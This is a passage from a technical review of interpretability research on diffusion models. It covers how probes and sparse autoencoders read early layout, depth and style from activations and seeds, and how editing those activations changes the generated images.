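In *DiffusionBrowser*, Hong, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared probes directly with xhat_0. They wanted to give users a preview of a video in the first few steps of generation. To train their decoders, they generated 1,000 videos with Wan 2.1, a 30-block video diffusion transformer. Another model labelled the videos with depth, surface direction and base colour (colour without lighting). Linear probes at different blocks and steps then predicted these properties and the finished frames.

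The table compares a linear probe's prediction of the frames with the images decoded from xhat_0 over a 50-step run. PSNR measures pixel accuracy on a logarithmic scale, where an increase of three points means half the squared error. LPIPS measures perceptual difference using the activations of an image-recognition network, and lower is better.

| Steps completed | Frames, PSNR: xhat_0 | Frames, PSNR: probe | Frames, LPIPS: xhat_0 | Frames, LPIPS: probe | Depth, PSNR: probe |
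|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 50 | 12.07 | 14.74 | 0.751 | 0.706 | 14.52 |
| 4 of 50 | 15.65 | 17.19 | 0.522 | 0.571 | 15.35 |
| 6 of 50 | 18.01 | 18.50 | 0.369 | 0.511 | 15.62 |
| 8 of 50 | 19.59 | 19.18 | 0.279 | 0.482 | 15.69 |
| 10 of 50 | 20.69 | 19.60 | 0.224 | 0.464 | 15.69 |

After two steps, the probe's squared error is only a little over half that of xhat_0, so the activations contain information about the outcome that the network's own guess lacks. But xhat_0 overtakes the probe at step 8 by pixel accuracy, and is ahead at step 4 by LPIPS. The measures differ because LPIPS penalises blur, while a blurry average lowers pixel error when the outcome is uncertain. Much of the long delay between decoding an object and seeing it in Chen and colleagues' study may therefore come from which image they chose to look at.

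In the depth column, linear probes score almost as well after two steps as after ten. When Hong and colleagues trained a larger nonlinear decoder on the same task, its depth score rose from 14.86 to 17.86 over those steps, so the early plateau is partly a limit of linear probes. The same could be true of Chen and colleagues' plateau at step 5, especially since a probe on a 16 by 16 layer produces only one value for each square of 32 by 32 pixels.

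The nonlinear decoder has four branches to counter the blurring that averaging produces. Hong and colleagues trained each branch with a loss that favours one plausible outcome, and trained the average of the branches to match the data as a whole. In a user study, 35 people chose the resulting previews over decoded xhat_0 75% of the time as the better guide to the video's content, although they could also consult the depth and colour maps.

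Predictions of depth and surface direction levelled off between about the 10th and 20th blocks and worsened at the last block, while predictions of the finished frames kept improving. This fits the idea that the last blocks of a transformer convert content into the output format.

### Editing the activations that the probes read

Chen and colleagues tested whether the network uses the decoded layout by trying to move objects. They shifted each test picture's object mask by 90 to 120 pixels in both directions (the pictures are 512 pixels wide), then restarted the run with the same prompt and starting noise. During the first five steps, they paused the run at the decoder's self-attention layers and used the gradient of the frozen probe's error to adjust the activations until the probe's output matched the shifted mask. After each adjustment, they continued the run with the altered activations.

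The experiment produced 1,855 edited pictures, using five shifted masks for each of the 371 test pictures. The median Dice score between the shifted mask and the object in the edited picture was 0.69. The unedited pictures, whose objects already partly overlapped the shifted masks, gave a baseline median of 0.46. For depth, Chen and colleagues shifted the whole depth map and edited every self-attention layer during the first three steps. The median error against the shifted map was 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the unedited pictures.

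The edits changed the pictures in the intended direction, which is good evidence that these activations affect layout rather than merely correlate with it. Control was incomplete, since a score of 0.69 leaves considerable mismatch. In a preliminary test, editing beyond the first five steps for objects, or the first three for depth, made almost no further difference. Chen and colleagues always started editing at the first step, so the test doesn't show which of the early steps mattered most.

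Hong and colleagues used their preview decoder in a similar way, changing activations after 10% of the steps so that the decoded colour, depth or surface direction moved toward a chosen target. In some examples, the colour of a scene changed while its lighting and texture stayed the same. Large changes to geometry often failed, even though the decoder could read geometry at the same step. A sphere added at the 20th block gradually dissolved over the following steps, and an attempt to remove half of a depth map also failed. They suggest several causes, including the small size of the video model, the limited capacity of their decoder, and edits that push activations outside the range that occurred in training.

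### With a deterministic sampler, the seed fixes the label

It is tempting to read a rising accuracy curve as information about the picture accumulating in the network. For a deterministic sampler such as DDIM, this can't be right. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeds to Semantics*, state the reason as their Proposition 1. Let Phi_t stand for all the sampling steps that remain after x_t, and let C be a classifier that labels the finished image. The label is then

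Y = C(Phi_t(x_t))

Nothing random remains on the right-hand side, so x_t determines Y completely. In terms of entropy H and mutual information I,

H(Y | x_t) = 0 and I(x_t; Y) = H(Y)

With ten equally common classes, the label's entropy H(Y) is 3.32 bits. The starting noise, often called the seed, carries all 3.32 bits, and so does every later state up to the finished image. Mutual information with the label therefore can't distinguish an early step from a late one. Chen, Wei and colleagues use the term "semantic accessibility" for how easily a given probe can recover the label, which does change between steps.

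The same reasoning extends to activations. A block's activations h_t are a function of the noisy state x_t, the timestep and the prompt c, if there is one. A function can't add information to its inputs, so

I(h_t; Y) ≤ I(x_t, c; Y) ≤ H(Y)

Activations therefore never contain more information about the outcome than the current latent and prompt do. When a linear probe succeeds on activations at step 5 but fails on the latent, the network has converted information already in its inputs into a form the probe can read. It has already done part of the computation that would otherwise happen in later steps.

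### Predicting a smile from pure noise

Chen, Wei and colleagues tested how much of this information a probe can recover. They generated 170,000 faces with a model trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and 500,000 images with each of the models for CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). The models took no prompt and used 100 DDIM steps. Classifiers trained on real photographs labelled the finished images. The probes were nonlinear convolutional networks, trained from scratch for each step, that read the noisy image x_t rather than the activations of the denoising network.

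Chen, Wei and colleagues use a time scale that runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished image). At t = 1, a probe trained on generation runs predicted whether the finished face would be smiling with 60.87% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The same kind of probe scored 50.37% when trained on the same kind of finished faces with fresh noise added at the same level. The probes on generation runs remained more accurate at high and intermediate noise, by up to 14.4 percentage points.

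A second attribute, which the dataset calls "Male", gave a smaller difference in the same direction. Accuracy from the seed was 58.93%, compared with 51.07% and 51.57% in two repetitions with fresh noise.

Some runs were much more predictable than others. Chen, Wei and colleagues grouped the finished images by how confidently the classifier labelled them and trained separate probes on each group.

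| Images | Classifier confidence | Chance | Pure noise (t = 1) | Halfway (t = 0.5) | Finished image (t = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Highest tenth | 10% | 47.0% | 56.9% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lowest tenth | 10% | 18.1% | 21.8% | 41.4% |
| CelebA, seven attributes | Highest fifth | 50% | 74.3–89.2% | 89.9–97.0% | 99.4–99.9% |
| CelebA, seven attributes | Lowest fifth | 50% | 48.9–52.2% | 51.0–56.9% | 61.3–86.4% |

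When generated CIFAR-10 images are sorted into ten groups by classifier confidence, a probe given only the initial random noise correctly predicts the object almost half the time in the most confident group. The average across all ten groups is 34%. Accuracy is low in the bottom groups partly because of the labels, since these images lie near the classifier's decision boundary. Even a probe on the finished image gets only 41.4% of them right. Confidence is known only after a run ends, so this sorting can't identify predictable seeds in advance.

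Chen, Wei and colleagues tested whether the probes had memorised which seeds went with which labels by shuffling the CIFAR-10 labels. The probes fit much of the shuffled training data, with an average accuracy of 76%, but their accuracy on held-out seeds was 10.03%, which is chance.

A second control kept the same MNIST network and starting noises but replaced DDIM with DDPM, so the starting noise no longer determined the digit. Accuracy in predicting the digit from the starting noise dropped to between 9.78% and 10.18% for every combination of training and test groups. With DDIM, it had been 84.19% for the most confident group and 29.21% for the least confident. The information about the digit in the starting noise therefore comes from the deterministic path between noise and image. Chen, Wei and colleagues ran this control on MNIST only.

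These accuracies are lower limits, since a better probe might recover more from a seed. Linear discriminant analysis assigned 91.9% of the most confident MNIST seeds to the correct digit, against 84.2% for the convolutional probe. The comparison is rough because the linear result comes from a visualisation, not the main test. The linear method's higher accuracy would make sense if the relation between noise and digit depended on exact pixel positions, which convolutional networks with pooling partly discard.

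### No sharp transition and no fixed order

Accuracy generally rose smoothly along the run, without a sudden jump at any step. This is consistent with the narrow windows that speciation theory predicts, because those windows concern when a noisy image determines its class, averaged over all the ways denoising could finish, whereas a DDIM state can finish in only one way. For the most confident CIFAR-10 group, accuracy rose by only ten points between pure noise and t = 0.5, where the image has a weight of 0.29 in the mixture of image and noise. Most of the improvement came in the second half of the run.

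The seven face attributes didn't follow a consistent coarse-to-fine order either. In the most confident group, black hair was the first to reach 90% accuracy, at t = 0.90. Smiling followed at t = 0.60, Male at 0.50 and an open mouth at 0.45. In the second-least confident group, Male and lipstick were first, at t = 0.25, and black hair never reached 90%. When Chen, Wei and colleagues tested how well a classifier could recognise each attribute in blurred photographs, Male was the most robust to blurring, yet it was among the later attributes to reach 90% in the most confident group.

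A 90% threshold is a crude way to determine when an attribute becomes decodable, since some attributes are hard to classify even in the finished image. Several attributes also overlap heavily. For example, lipstick and heavy makeup have the same label in 94% of the faces. Still, the results suggest that the order in which attributes become decodable may not match their size in the picture.

### Why noised photographs give a different curve

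In the two-class example, where clean images lie at +mu and −mu, the best possible accuracy on the coarse distinction was 54% for photographs noised to sigma = 100.

If DDIM generates the images, each path is deterministic, and two paths can't cross. The score along mu is zero at the midpoint between the classes, so a run that starts on the positive side stays there and ends at +mu. A linear probe can therefore predict the class with 100% accuracy from which side the starting noise is on, at sigma = 100 or any higher noise level. With DDPM, fresh noise can carry the run across the midpoint, and the probe's accuracy is again limited to 54%.

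With an ideal network and no prompt, DDIM states at a given noise level have the same distribution as noised photographs, so the activations also have the same distribution in both designs. The designs differ in which clean image is paired with each noisy one. Adding noise to a photograph destroys information about it, but in DDIM sampling the seed determines the final image.

In the toy example, the relationship between seed and class is so simple that a linear probe can predict the class from the start. The relationship is far more complicated in real models, which is why accuracy on CIFAR-10 begins at 34% and rises as fewer steps remain. An accuracy curve from noised photographs mainly shows how much information survives the noise and how well the network organises it, while a curve from DDIM runs shows how well a probe can predict the result of the remaining steps without running them.

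This may also help explain why Hong and colleagues' probe beat xhat_0 after two steps. The network learns to average over every clean video that fits the noisy one, as if the noise were independent of the video. A probe trained on finished runs can learn which of those videos the sampler tends to produce from that state, as well as the effects of guidance.

### What the prompt supplies and what the seed supplies

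Without a prompt, any information a probe decodes at the start of a run comes from the seed. In a text-to-image run, the prompt usually names the category, and cross-attention carries that information into the activations from the first step. A probe that detects "dog" at that point may only be detecting the prompt's influence. The prompt can also affect layout, since a request for a portrait makes a large central figure likely. Chen and colleagues changed the prompt and the seed together for each picture, so their scores don't separate the two effects. Tinaz and colleagues found that sparse features predict layout from the first step, but this may also partly reflect the prompt.

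One way to isolate the effect of the starting noise is to combine each noise with many prompts. In *The Crystal Ball Hypothesis in diffusion models*, Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) used 20,000 starting noises and 25 prompts, five for each of five objects, such as a bear or a sports ball. They recorded where the object appeared in each finished picture, then trained an object detector to predict those locations from the starting noise alone.

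The detector's score, mAP50, runs from 0 to 1 and counts a predicted box as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. For sports balls, the detector scored 0.325. A detector trained on shuffled labels scored 0.201, because objects tend to appear near the centre whatever the noise. The difference of 0.124 is how much the detector gained from information in the seed. Training on all five objects together gave 0.333, so the preferred locations were largely the same across objects.

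When the detector also had to classify the object, its score fell to 0.091. Ban and colleagues conclude that the noise influences where an object appears but not what it is. Their design almost guarantees that the noise won't appear to affect the object's category, since they ran each noise with prompts for all five objects. Chen, Wei and colleagues' results show that a seed determines the category when no prompt specifies one.

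Ban and colleagues also cut out the patches of starting noise that most reliably attracted objects and pasted them into other starting noises. An object then appeared at the new location in 44.5% of cases, compared with 8.5% when they filled the location with newly drawn noise of the same mean and variance. This shows that local patterns in the starting noise causally affect layout.

The prompt and the seed can both affect where an object appears, sometimes in opposite directions. Ban and colleagues asked for objects "on the right side" using three selected noises. When the noise favoured the right, 63.5% of the objects appeared there and 6.3% on the left. When it favoured the left, 35.0% appeared on the right and 32.5% on the left. Because the test used only three noises, these percentages are illustrative.

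Other studies also find that the seed influences a picture's layout. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that pictures made from one seed with different prompts often share pose, colour gradients and composition. Li, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 for four objects of various kinds and found that the objects tended to appear in certain areas of the picture, depending on the seed. PixArt-α behaved similarly. The seed also affected how often the count was right. Among five seeds, each tested on 480 pictures, the best produced four objects 41.0% of the time and the worst 28.3%. On new categories, the best seed scored 38.3% and the worst 17.5%.

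The seed's influence on layout may vary between models. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) selected sets of seeds to make compositions more varied. This worked in Stable Diffusion 2.0 but not in SDXL Turbo, a model that generates images in very few steps.

Separating prompt from seed also matters for probes that predict image quality. In *Diffusion Probe*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small convolutional network on early cross-attention maps to predict ImageReward, a score that estimates how much people would like a picture for a given prompt. In FLUX.1, a transformer model, the predictions' rank correlation with the final score was 0.52 at step 1 of 25, 0.76 at step 5 and 0.79 at step 10. SDXL, a U-Net, showed the same early rise and plateau.

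These correlations come from a test set of 5,000 prompts, so a probe can score well by detecting which prompts are difficult. That does not help when choosing among seeds for the same prompt. When Cui and colleagues used the probe to pick the best of ten seeds, the average ImageReward rose from 1.02 to only 1.06 in FLUX.1, and from 0.71 to 0.82 in SDXL.

*Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Guo, Wei and Jing, 2026) reports much stronger forecasts. Its probe, which receives the prompt as well as the activations, reached a correlation of 0.99 for ImageReward after 20% of the steps in four models. Picking the best of five seeds raised FLUX.1's average score from 0.92 to 1.79. In a separate test on 1,000 captions, however, picking the best of ten gave about 1.36, and the best of 100 about 1.45. More candidates should raise the score of the best one, so these results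 are hard to reconcile with an almost perfect forecast.

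## Sparse features in Stable Diffusion: predicting and changing layout and style

Tinaz and colleagues used sparse autoencoders instead of probes to look for early signs of layout. They used the resulting features to predict where objects would appear in Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, and then to change layout and style partway through generation.

### Training the autoencoders

The training images came from 200,000 captions in LAION-COCO, a collection of web images with machine-written captions. Each run took 50 DDIM steps with a guidance scale of 7.5. Tinaz and colleagues saved activations near the start (t = 1.0), in the middle (t = 0.5) and at the end (t = 0.0). If t = 0.5 corresponds to timestep 500 of 1000, the noisy latent at that point weights the image by about 0.53 and the noise by about 0.85, so the input already contains much of the picture.

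The bottleneck block has an 8 by 8 grid of positions, and its two neighbours have 16 by 16 grids. Every position holds 1,280 numbers. Tinaz and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each of the 18 combinations of block, timestep and pass (with or without the prompt). They trained two versions of each, one with 10 active features per position and one with 20, chosen from a dictionary of 5,120 features.

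Training minimised the squared reconstruction error plus a small extra term for features that had stopped activating. This term trains those features to reconstruct the error left by the active ones, because otherwise part of the dictionary would go unused.

The table gives the percentage of variance that the autoencoders with 20 active features explained.

| Block | Pass | t = 1.0 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.0 |
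|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bottleneck | With prompt | 60.5 | 45.1 | 44.8 |
| Bottleneck | With prompt | 63.3 | 57.0 | 57.3 |
| After the bottleneck | With prompt | 65.3 | 52.9 | 52.5 |
| Before the bottleneck | Without prompt | 66.9 | 44.5 | 44.6 |
| Bottleneck | Without prompt | 72.6 | 57.0 | 57.6 |
| After the bottleneck | Without prompt | 77.7 | 53.3 | 52.5 |

With 10 active features, the figures were lower, down to 36.4%. The dictionaries therefore miss a large part of each block's update, and that part may still contain content that the features fail to predict. But a poor fit can't explain why layout is hardest to predict at the first step, because the dictionaries fit best there.

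### Naming the features

Researchers often label a feature by giving a language model the captions of the images that most activate that feature and asking what the captions have in common. Tinaz and colleagues avoided this method because the answers depend on how the prompt is worded and the cost limits each label to a few dozen images. Instead, they generated images from 40,000 new captions and used vision models to label the features.

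One model, RAM, lists what is in the finished picture. A second, Grounding DINO, locates each item, and a third, SAM, outlines it. The program then rescales a feature's activation map to between 0 and 1 and marks every position above 0.1 as active. If the active region and an object's outline have an IoU above 0.5, the program labels the feature with that object's name. A feature can have several labels, and one in the block after the bottleneck had "field", "pasture" and "football field".

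Tinaz and colleagues represented each feature by the average of its labels' Word2Vec vectors. Word2Vec is an older language tool that assigns similar vectors to words used in similar contexts.

The outlines come from the finished picture, even when the activations come from the first step. A feature at t = 1.0 is labelled "dog" because it is active where a dog appears 50 steps later. The dictionary is learned without labels, but naming its features uses labels much as a probe would, and favours features that predict the finished picture. The later tests use other captions, so this isn't circular.

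Most of the features that Tinaz and colleagues inspected were active over a region with one kind of content, such as pavement, a face or the food on a plate. Others were active almost evenly across the picture and may represent its style or setting. A third group was active only at fixed places, such as a corner or a border, whatever the picture showed. Tinaz and colleagues suspect these are artefacts that reduce the autoencoder's error when it can't find enough meaningful features.

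### Predicting the layout from the first step

To predict where an object will appear, the program takes the most active features at each position (i, j) and combines their word vectors into one vector, e_ij. It then compares e_ij with the word vector w of a noun from the prompt:

mask(i, j) = 1 if cos(e_ij, w) > threshold, and 0 otherwise

For the prompt "Several men walking on the dirt with palm trees in the background", this gives separate masks for the men, the dirt and the trees. Tinaz and colleagues scored such masks on 5,000 further captions, treating the vision models' outlines as correct.

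At the first step, masks derived from bottleneck activations had a mean IoU of about 0.26, even though the posterior mean at that step contained no recognisable trace of the scene. These activations come from the middle of the network's first pass, before the sampler has changed the noise.

With a deterministic sampler, the seed and the prompt fix the composition before the first step, so the result is better understood as showing how early a simple procedure can read part of it. Tinaz and colleagues instead describe the composition as emerging in that step. The prompt also supplies the noun, and the evaluation leaves out nouns that the vision models didn't find in the finished picture. The score therefore measures how well the features locate an object that is known to appear, and is weak evidence of whether they could identify one.

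Accuracy rose by t = 0.5 and then levelled off, so Tinaz and colleagues conclude that the layout is mostly final by the middle of the run. The plateau is weaker evidence for this than it seems. They report that the predicted masks at t = 0.0 were often better than the outlines used to score them. In one picture of a church, the mask at t = 0.0 left out the doors and windows, probably because more specific features were active there instead. If the reference outline includes the whole building, this refinement lowers the score. They also tested only three timesteps, so accuracy could have levelled off well before the midpoint, as it did a third of the way through for Chen and colleagues' probes.

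The block after the bottleneck generally gave the best masks, and the bottleneck generally gave the worst. Tinaz and colleagues attribute the bottleneck's result to its coarse grid, in which one position covers 64 by 64 pixels of a 512-pixel picture. The other two blocks both have 16 by 16 positions, so resolution can't explain the difference between them. Chen and colleagues' depth results were also better in the second half of the U-Net. Still, all three blocks allowed rough layout prediction, and Tinaz and colleagues saw no strong specialisation among them.

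### How much of the score is chance?

Tinaz and colleagues give no chance level for IoU in their text, so 0.26 is hard to judge. Captions often name large things, such as a field or a building, and marking the whole image would score 0.26 for anything that fills 26% of it.

Knowing where things usually appear in pictures would improve on that guess, since skies are usually at the top and single objects near the centre. Features that are active at fixed places could accidentally capture these regularities. A feature that is always active along the top border will often overlap with sky, and may be labelled "sky" even though it doesn't respond to anything in the particular picture. Ban and colleagues' detector kept more than half of its score when trained on shuffled labels, which shows how much such regularities can contribute. A comparable control here would score each predicted mask against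 a different picture that contains the same object.

At the first step, the pass without the prompt receives only random noise and an empty prompt, so any information about the particular layout must come from the seed. Tinaz and colleagues could still extract a coarse layout from this pass, but less accurately than from the pass with the prompt.

The gap between the passes suggests that the prompt contributes to the score, though not necessarily by adding information about location. When the prompt mentions palm trees, features with tree-like labels are more likely to be active somewhere, and those labels can then be matched to words in the prompt. At later steps the comparison isolates the prompt's effect less well, because both passes receive a latent that the prompt has already shaped.

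### Do the features become more specific?

Tinaz and colleagues also used two measures to compare feature labels at the three timesteps. Cohesion measures how close a feature's labels are, on average, to their mean word vector. (They call this a cosine distance, but they treat higher values as purer, which only makes sense for a similarity.) The second measure is the average cosine similarity between the mean vectors of different features, which is low when the features have distinct meanings.

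| Timestep | Cohesion | Similarity between features |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.588 | 0.433 |
| 0.5 | 0.639 | 0.363 |
| 0.0 | 0.664 | 0.344 |

Both measures moved in the expected direction, mostly in the first half of the run. Tinaz and colleagues interpret this as features becoming purer and more distinct during generation.

The number of labels per feature could produce the same pattern. For n word vectors of equal length, each with cosine similarity r to every other, the cohesion is

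sqrt((1 + (n − 1) r) / n)

With r = 0.2, ten labels give a cohesion of 0.53 and three labels give 0.68, although the labels are equally unrelated in both cases. Averages over many labels also resemble one another more than averages over a few. An activation map at t = 1.0 matches the final objects only loosely, so it may overlap with a different object in each picture and produce a longer list of labels. The two measures would then reflect how well early activity lines up with the finished picture, which the layout test already measures.

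The averages also can't show that any one feature became more specific over time, because each timestep has its own dictionary. Feature 500 at t = 1.0 has no built-in relation to feature 500 at t = 0.5, so the averages compare three separate populations of features. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) raise this as a general limit of training one dictionary per timestep.

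### Moving an object into a chosen quadrant

So far the evidence is correlational. To test whether the features affect the picture, Tinaz and colleagues tried to confine an object to one quadrant by editing the bottleneck. They looked up every feature whose labels include the object's name, then changed the block's update Delta at each position:

inside the quadrant: Delta(i, j) + beta ‖z(i, j)‖ Σ f_c

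elsewhere: Delta(i, j) − Σ f_c

Here f_c is the dictionary direction of feature c, the sum runs over the selected features, z(i, j) is the sparse code at position (i, j), and beta sets the strength of the edit. The edit changes the update directly instead of decoding an altered code, so it preserves the part of the update that the autoencoder can't reconstruct.

Tinaz and colleagues present this as equivalent to setting the object's features to a high value inside the quadrant and to zero elsewhere, but the match is only approximate. Subtracting one unit of f_c lowers a feature's strength by 1, so a strength of 1 becomes 0, but a strength of 5 becomes 4 and an inactive feature goes to -1.

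The experiment used ten common objects, including a bee, a book, a dog and a car, and targeted all four quadrants of the image. The segmentation model CLIPSeg scored how well each pixel of the edited image matched the object's name, and an edit counted as successful if the centre of mass of these scores fell in the target quadrant. The step counts below assume evenly spaced steps.

| Stage | Range of t | Steps | Strength beta | Success |
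|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1.0 to 0.6 | 20 | 4000 | 80% |
| Middle | 0.6 to 0.2 | 20 | 400 | 35% |
| Final | 0.2 to 0 | 10 | 1000 | 23% |

The chance level of 25% is more reliable here than in most such tests, because an edit that moves nothing will match exactly one target in four if the same pictures are used for all four targets. The early result is far above 25%, so the bottleneck features can control layout. In the examples that Tinaz and colleagues show, other content often remained after the edit, such as the flower in a picture with a bee.

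In an earlier workshop version of the study, Tinaz and colleagues explain that they made the early edits by applying the dictionary from t = 1.0 throughout the early stage, the first 40% of the run, because it still worked at nearby timesteps. The 80% figure therefore doesn't show that editing the first step alone is enough, or that an edit starting at step 15 would still work. It is also unclear how far the dictionary should carry over, because Yeung and colleagues found that activations of the same bottleneck in Stable Diffusion 1.5 stay similar for only about the first 10 to 15 of 50 steps.

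### Why did the later edits fail?

Tinaz and colleagues conclude that the positions of prominent objects are final by the middle stage. However, their middle edits were only a tenth as strong as the early ones, and their final edits were a quarter as strong and applied over half as many steps. A weaker edit might fail even if the layout could still change.

Some evidence counts against this explanation. At the strength Tinaz and colleagues used, middle-stage edits already distorted the pictures without moving the objects, so stronger edits might only have done more damage. Placement scores for several strengths within one stage would settle the question, but the paper doesn't report them. Tinaz and colleagues expect that further tuning could improve the results.

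If the dictionary directions have a length of about 1, as is common in sparse autoencoders, the formula taken literally adds a vector thousands of times the size of the sparse code at the early strength. That vector would be far larger than the bottleneck's own update inside the quadrant. The edit would still show that layout responds to the bottleneck, but only with activations far outside their normal range.

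Tinaz and colleagues suggest two reasons why the edit had to be so strong. The U-Net's skip connections carry information around the bottleneck, so the edit doesn't affect that information, and the pass without the prompt also bypasses the edit. The second reason is less convincing if they edited only the pass with the prompt. The guidance formula multiplies any change in that pass's noise prediction by the guidance scale, so guidance should amplify the edit.

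By the middle of a run, the noisy latent contains the layout, and the skip connections can carry it from the first half of the U-Net to the second, bypassing the bottleneck. An edit at the bottleneck could then fail even if an edit to the finer-resolution blocks would succeed. The drop from 80% to 35% shows when this edit at this block stops working, which may be before the layout becomes impossible to change. Tinaz and colleagues name this bypass as a limitation and propose trying diffusion transformers, which lack the U-Net's bottleneck.

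Even so, other evidence, including Li and Chen's re-noising experiments, supports the idea that layout forms early. In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) suppressed object features in the larger model SDXL and found that whatever replaced an object often kept its shape or position.

Tinaz and colleagues treat the 35% as comparable to chance, although it is ten points higher, and they don't state how many pictures it is based on. One of their examples suggests a possible reason for the difference. When they tried to move a large book to the top-left quadrant during the middle stage, the book stayed where it was, but a tea cup in that quadrant turned into a second book. Such a change shifts the centre of mass toward the target without moving any object. The example also suggests that an object's category can sometimes still change after its position and rough size have become hard to alter.

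### Changing the style

For style, Tinaz and colleagues added a single feature's direction at every position of the bottleneck:

Delta(i, j) + beta × (‖z(i, j)‖ / Σ ‖z‖) × f_c

The fraction divides the total strength among the positions. The placement formula has no such division, so the strengths of the two kinds of edit are on different scales. Here beta was 8 in the early stage and 10 in the other two, so unequal strength is less of a concern.

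They chose three features at t = 0.5 by checking their labels and the images that activated them most. One feature was associated with a cartoon look, one with beaches and one with paintings. They applied each edit to 1000 prompts and used CLIP to measure how similar the resulting images were to the words in the feature's label list. Any increase in similarity counted as a success. They used LPIPS to compare each edited image with its unedited version.

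| Stage | Success | Average gain in similarity | Image change (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 69% | +0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 93% | +0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 78% | +0.006 | 0.114 |

(The study's text gives 78% for the early stage and 69% for the final one. The results for individual features, from which the averages come, agree with the order shown here.)

An edit that changed pictures in random ways would raise the similarity about half the time, so a 69% success rate is modest, and one of the three early features reached only 58%. The middle stage also had the largest average gain, about three times that of the other stages.

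In the examples, middle edits gave pictures a cartoon look or a sandy texture while objects stayed in place, and a higher beta strengthened the effect. Early edits rearranged the scene without giving it the intended style. Final edits changed only fine texture, even at high strength.

The choice of features favours the middle stage, because Tinaz and colleagues selected the three features by hand at t = 0.5 and then found counterparts at the other timesteps by matching word vectors. The labels are lists of object names, and two features with similar lists need not produce the same look. The similarity score has a related problem, because the target words, like the features, can differ between timesteps.

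An experiment in the workshop version partly answers this objection. Tinaz and colleagues hand-picked four features at t = 1.0 itself, including one for comic-book covers and one for game art. Early edits with these features produced recurring patterns of lines and edges but no consistent artistic style, though four features are a small sample from a dictionary of 5,120.

The final and early stages differ in how much similarity they gain per unit of LPIPS, which the success rates don't show. This ratio is about 0.05 for both the middle and final stages, and 0.01 for the early stage. The comparison is rough because neither scale is linear. It suggests that final edits still move the image toward the style but can't move it far, whereas early edits change the image a great deal but mostly not toward the style. The final stage had half as many steps, which may partly explain its small effect.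 Insufficient strength alone doesn't seem to explain it, since stronger final edits still changed little more than texture.

Tinaz and colleagues infer from these results that abstract properties such as artistic style emerge after the composition. However, they also found features active evenly across the picture at every timestep, including the first, and they take such features to represent things like style and setting. In Handke and colleagues' prompt comparisons, a black-and-white look became distinguishable before a window or a cat did. Some aspects of style therefore seem to take effect early when they come from the prompt. The early edits may have failed because a single direction at the bottleneck is a poor substitute for the prompt, which reaches cross-attention layers throughout the network.

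## Sparse dictionaries shared across timesteps and blocks

Tracking when a feature switches on and off during a run requires identifying the same feature at different timesteps. Tinaz and colleagues trained a separate dictionary for each timestep, so they could only match features afterwards by their labels. Other studies train one dictionary on many timesteps, and in one case on several blocks as well. Each feature number then refers to the same dictionary entry throughout, so researchers can plot a feature's strength over the run as an activity profile, although it is less clear what a rise in that profile means.

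### One dictionary for all steps

The simplest approach is to pool activations from every timestep and train one autoencoder on them, ignoring the timestep. Cywiński and Deja (2025) did this in *SAeUron* with TopK autoencoders. They used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on 20 objects in 50 styles, and recorded all 50 steps of each DDIM run. To choose which blocks to record, they disabled the cross-attention blocks one at a time. Disabling one block in the second half of the U-Net damaged objects the most, and disabling the next block almost erased the style. They trained a separate autoencoder on each of these two blocks.

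To find the features for a concept c, they compared images with and without it at each timestep. With m_i(t) as the average strength of feature i, the score is

score_i(t) = m_i(t | with c) / Σ_j m_j(t | with c) − m_i(t | without c) / Σ_j m_j(t | without c)

Each term is a share of the total activity at that timestep, so the score doesn't rise merely because all features become stronger.

The selected features tended to be active mostly in either the early steps or the middle and later ones. Many of the features selected for dogs responded to parts such as ears or paws. The early features covered areas of objects or backgrounds, but Cywiński and Deja could not say more precisely what these features represented. They also do not report how many features were early and how many were later.

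Cywiński and Deja also tested when the features could identify an image's class, using a classifier that compares each image with the five most similar ones. The classifier used only features from the pass without the prompt, over runs of 100 steps. Accuracy for objects improved as the run progressed, while accuracy for styles began to rise only around step 30. They suggest that style features emerge later than object features.

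That comparison does not separate timing from location, because the style and object features came from different blocks. It also uses only the pass without the prompt, so it misses any style that cross-attention supplies directly from the text. This may be why the result differs from that of Handke and colleagues, who found that a black-and-white look became distinguishable before a window or a cat did.

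To remove a concept, Cywiński and Deja multiplied its features by a negative number at every step. A classifier then failed to recognise the unwanted style in 95.8% of images, while still recognising other styles in 99.1%. For objects, the removal rate was 78.8%. The multiplier for some objects was as low as −30, which pushes the activation strongly in the opposite direction instead of just switching the feature off. The features clearly affect the picture, but these results can't show when, because the edits were made at every step.

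### Giving the autoencoder the timestep

Activations from noisy and nearly clean inputs differ in scale and average value. An autoencoder that ignores the timestep might therefore learn one feature for a dog under heavy noise and another for the same dog under light noise. Their profiles would look as if one concept had replaced another.

Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, try to compensate for this by adjusting each activation before encoding it:

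x_mod = x × (1 + scale(t)) + shift(t)

The adjustment has the same form as the adaptive layer normalisation in a diffusion transformer, and they initialised it from that layer. They trained a separate autoencoder for each of the 28 blocks of PixArt-α. They extracted the activations from captioned photographs with added noise, not from generation runs.

A dictionary that ignored the timestep reconstructed these activations almost as well as one that used it. On held-out data, using the timestep lowered mean squared error from 0.0123 to 0.0102 and raised the cosine similarity between original and reconstruction from 0.935 to 0.944. When the training used a random sixteenth of the image tokens, the cosine similarity rose from 0.962 to 0.964.

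The sparsity constraint is also loose. The dictionary has 16 times as many features as the activation has dimensions, and the target sparsity is 5%. If that means 5% of features are active at once, there are 0.8 active features per dimension, so good reconstruction is unsurprising.

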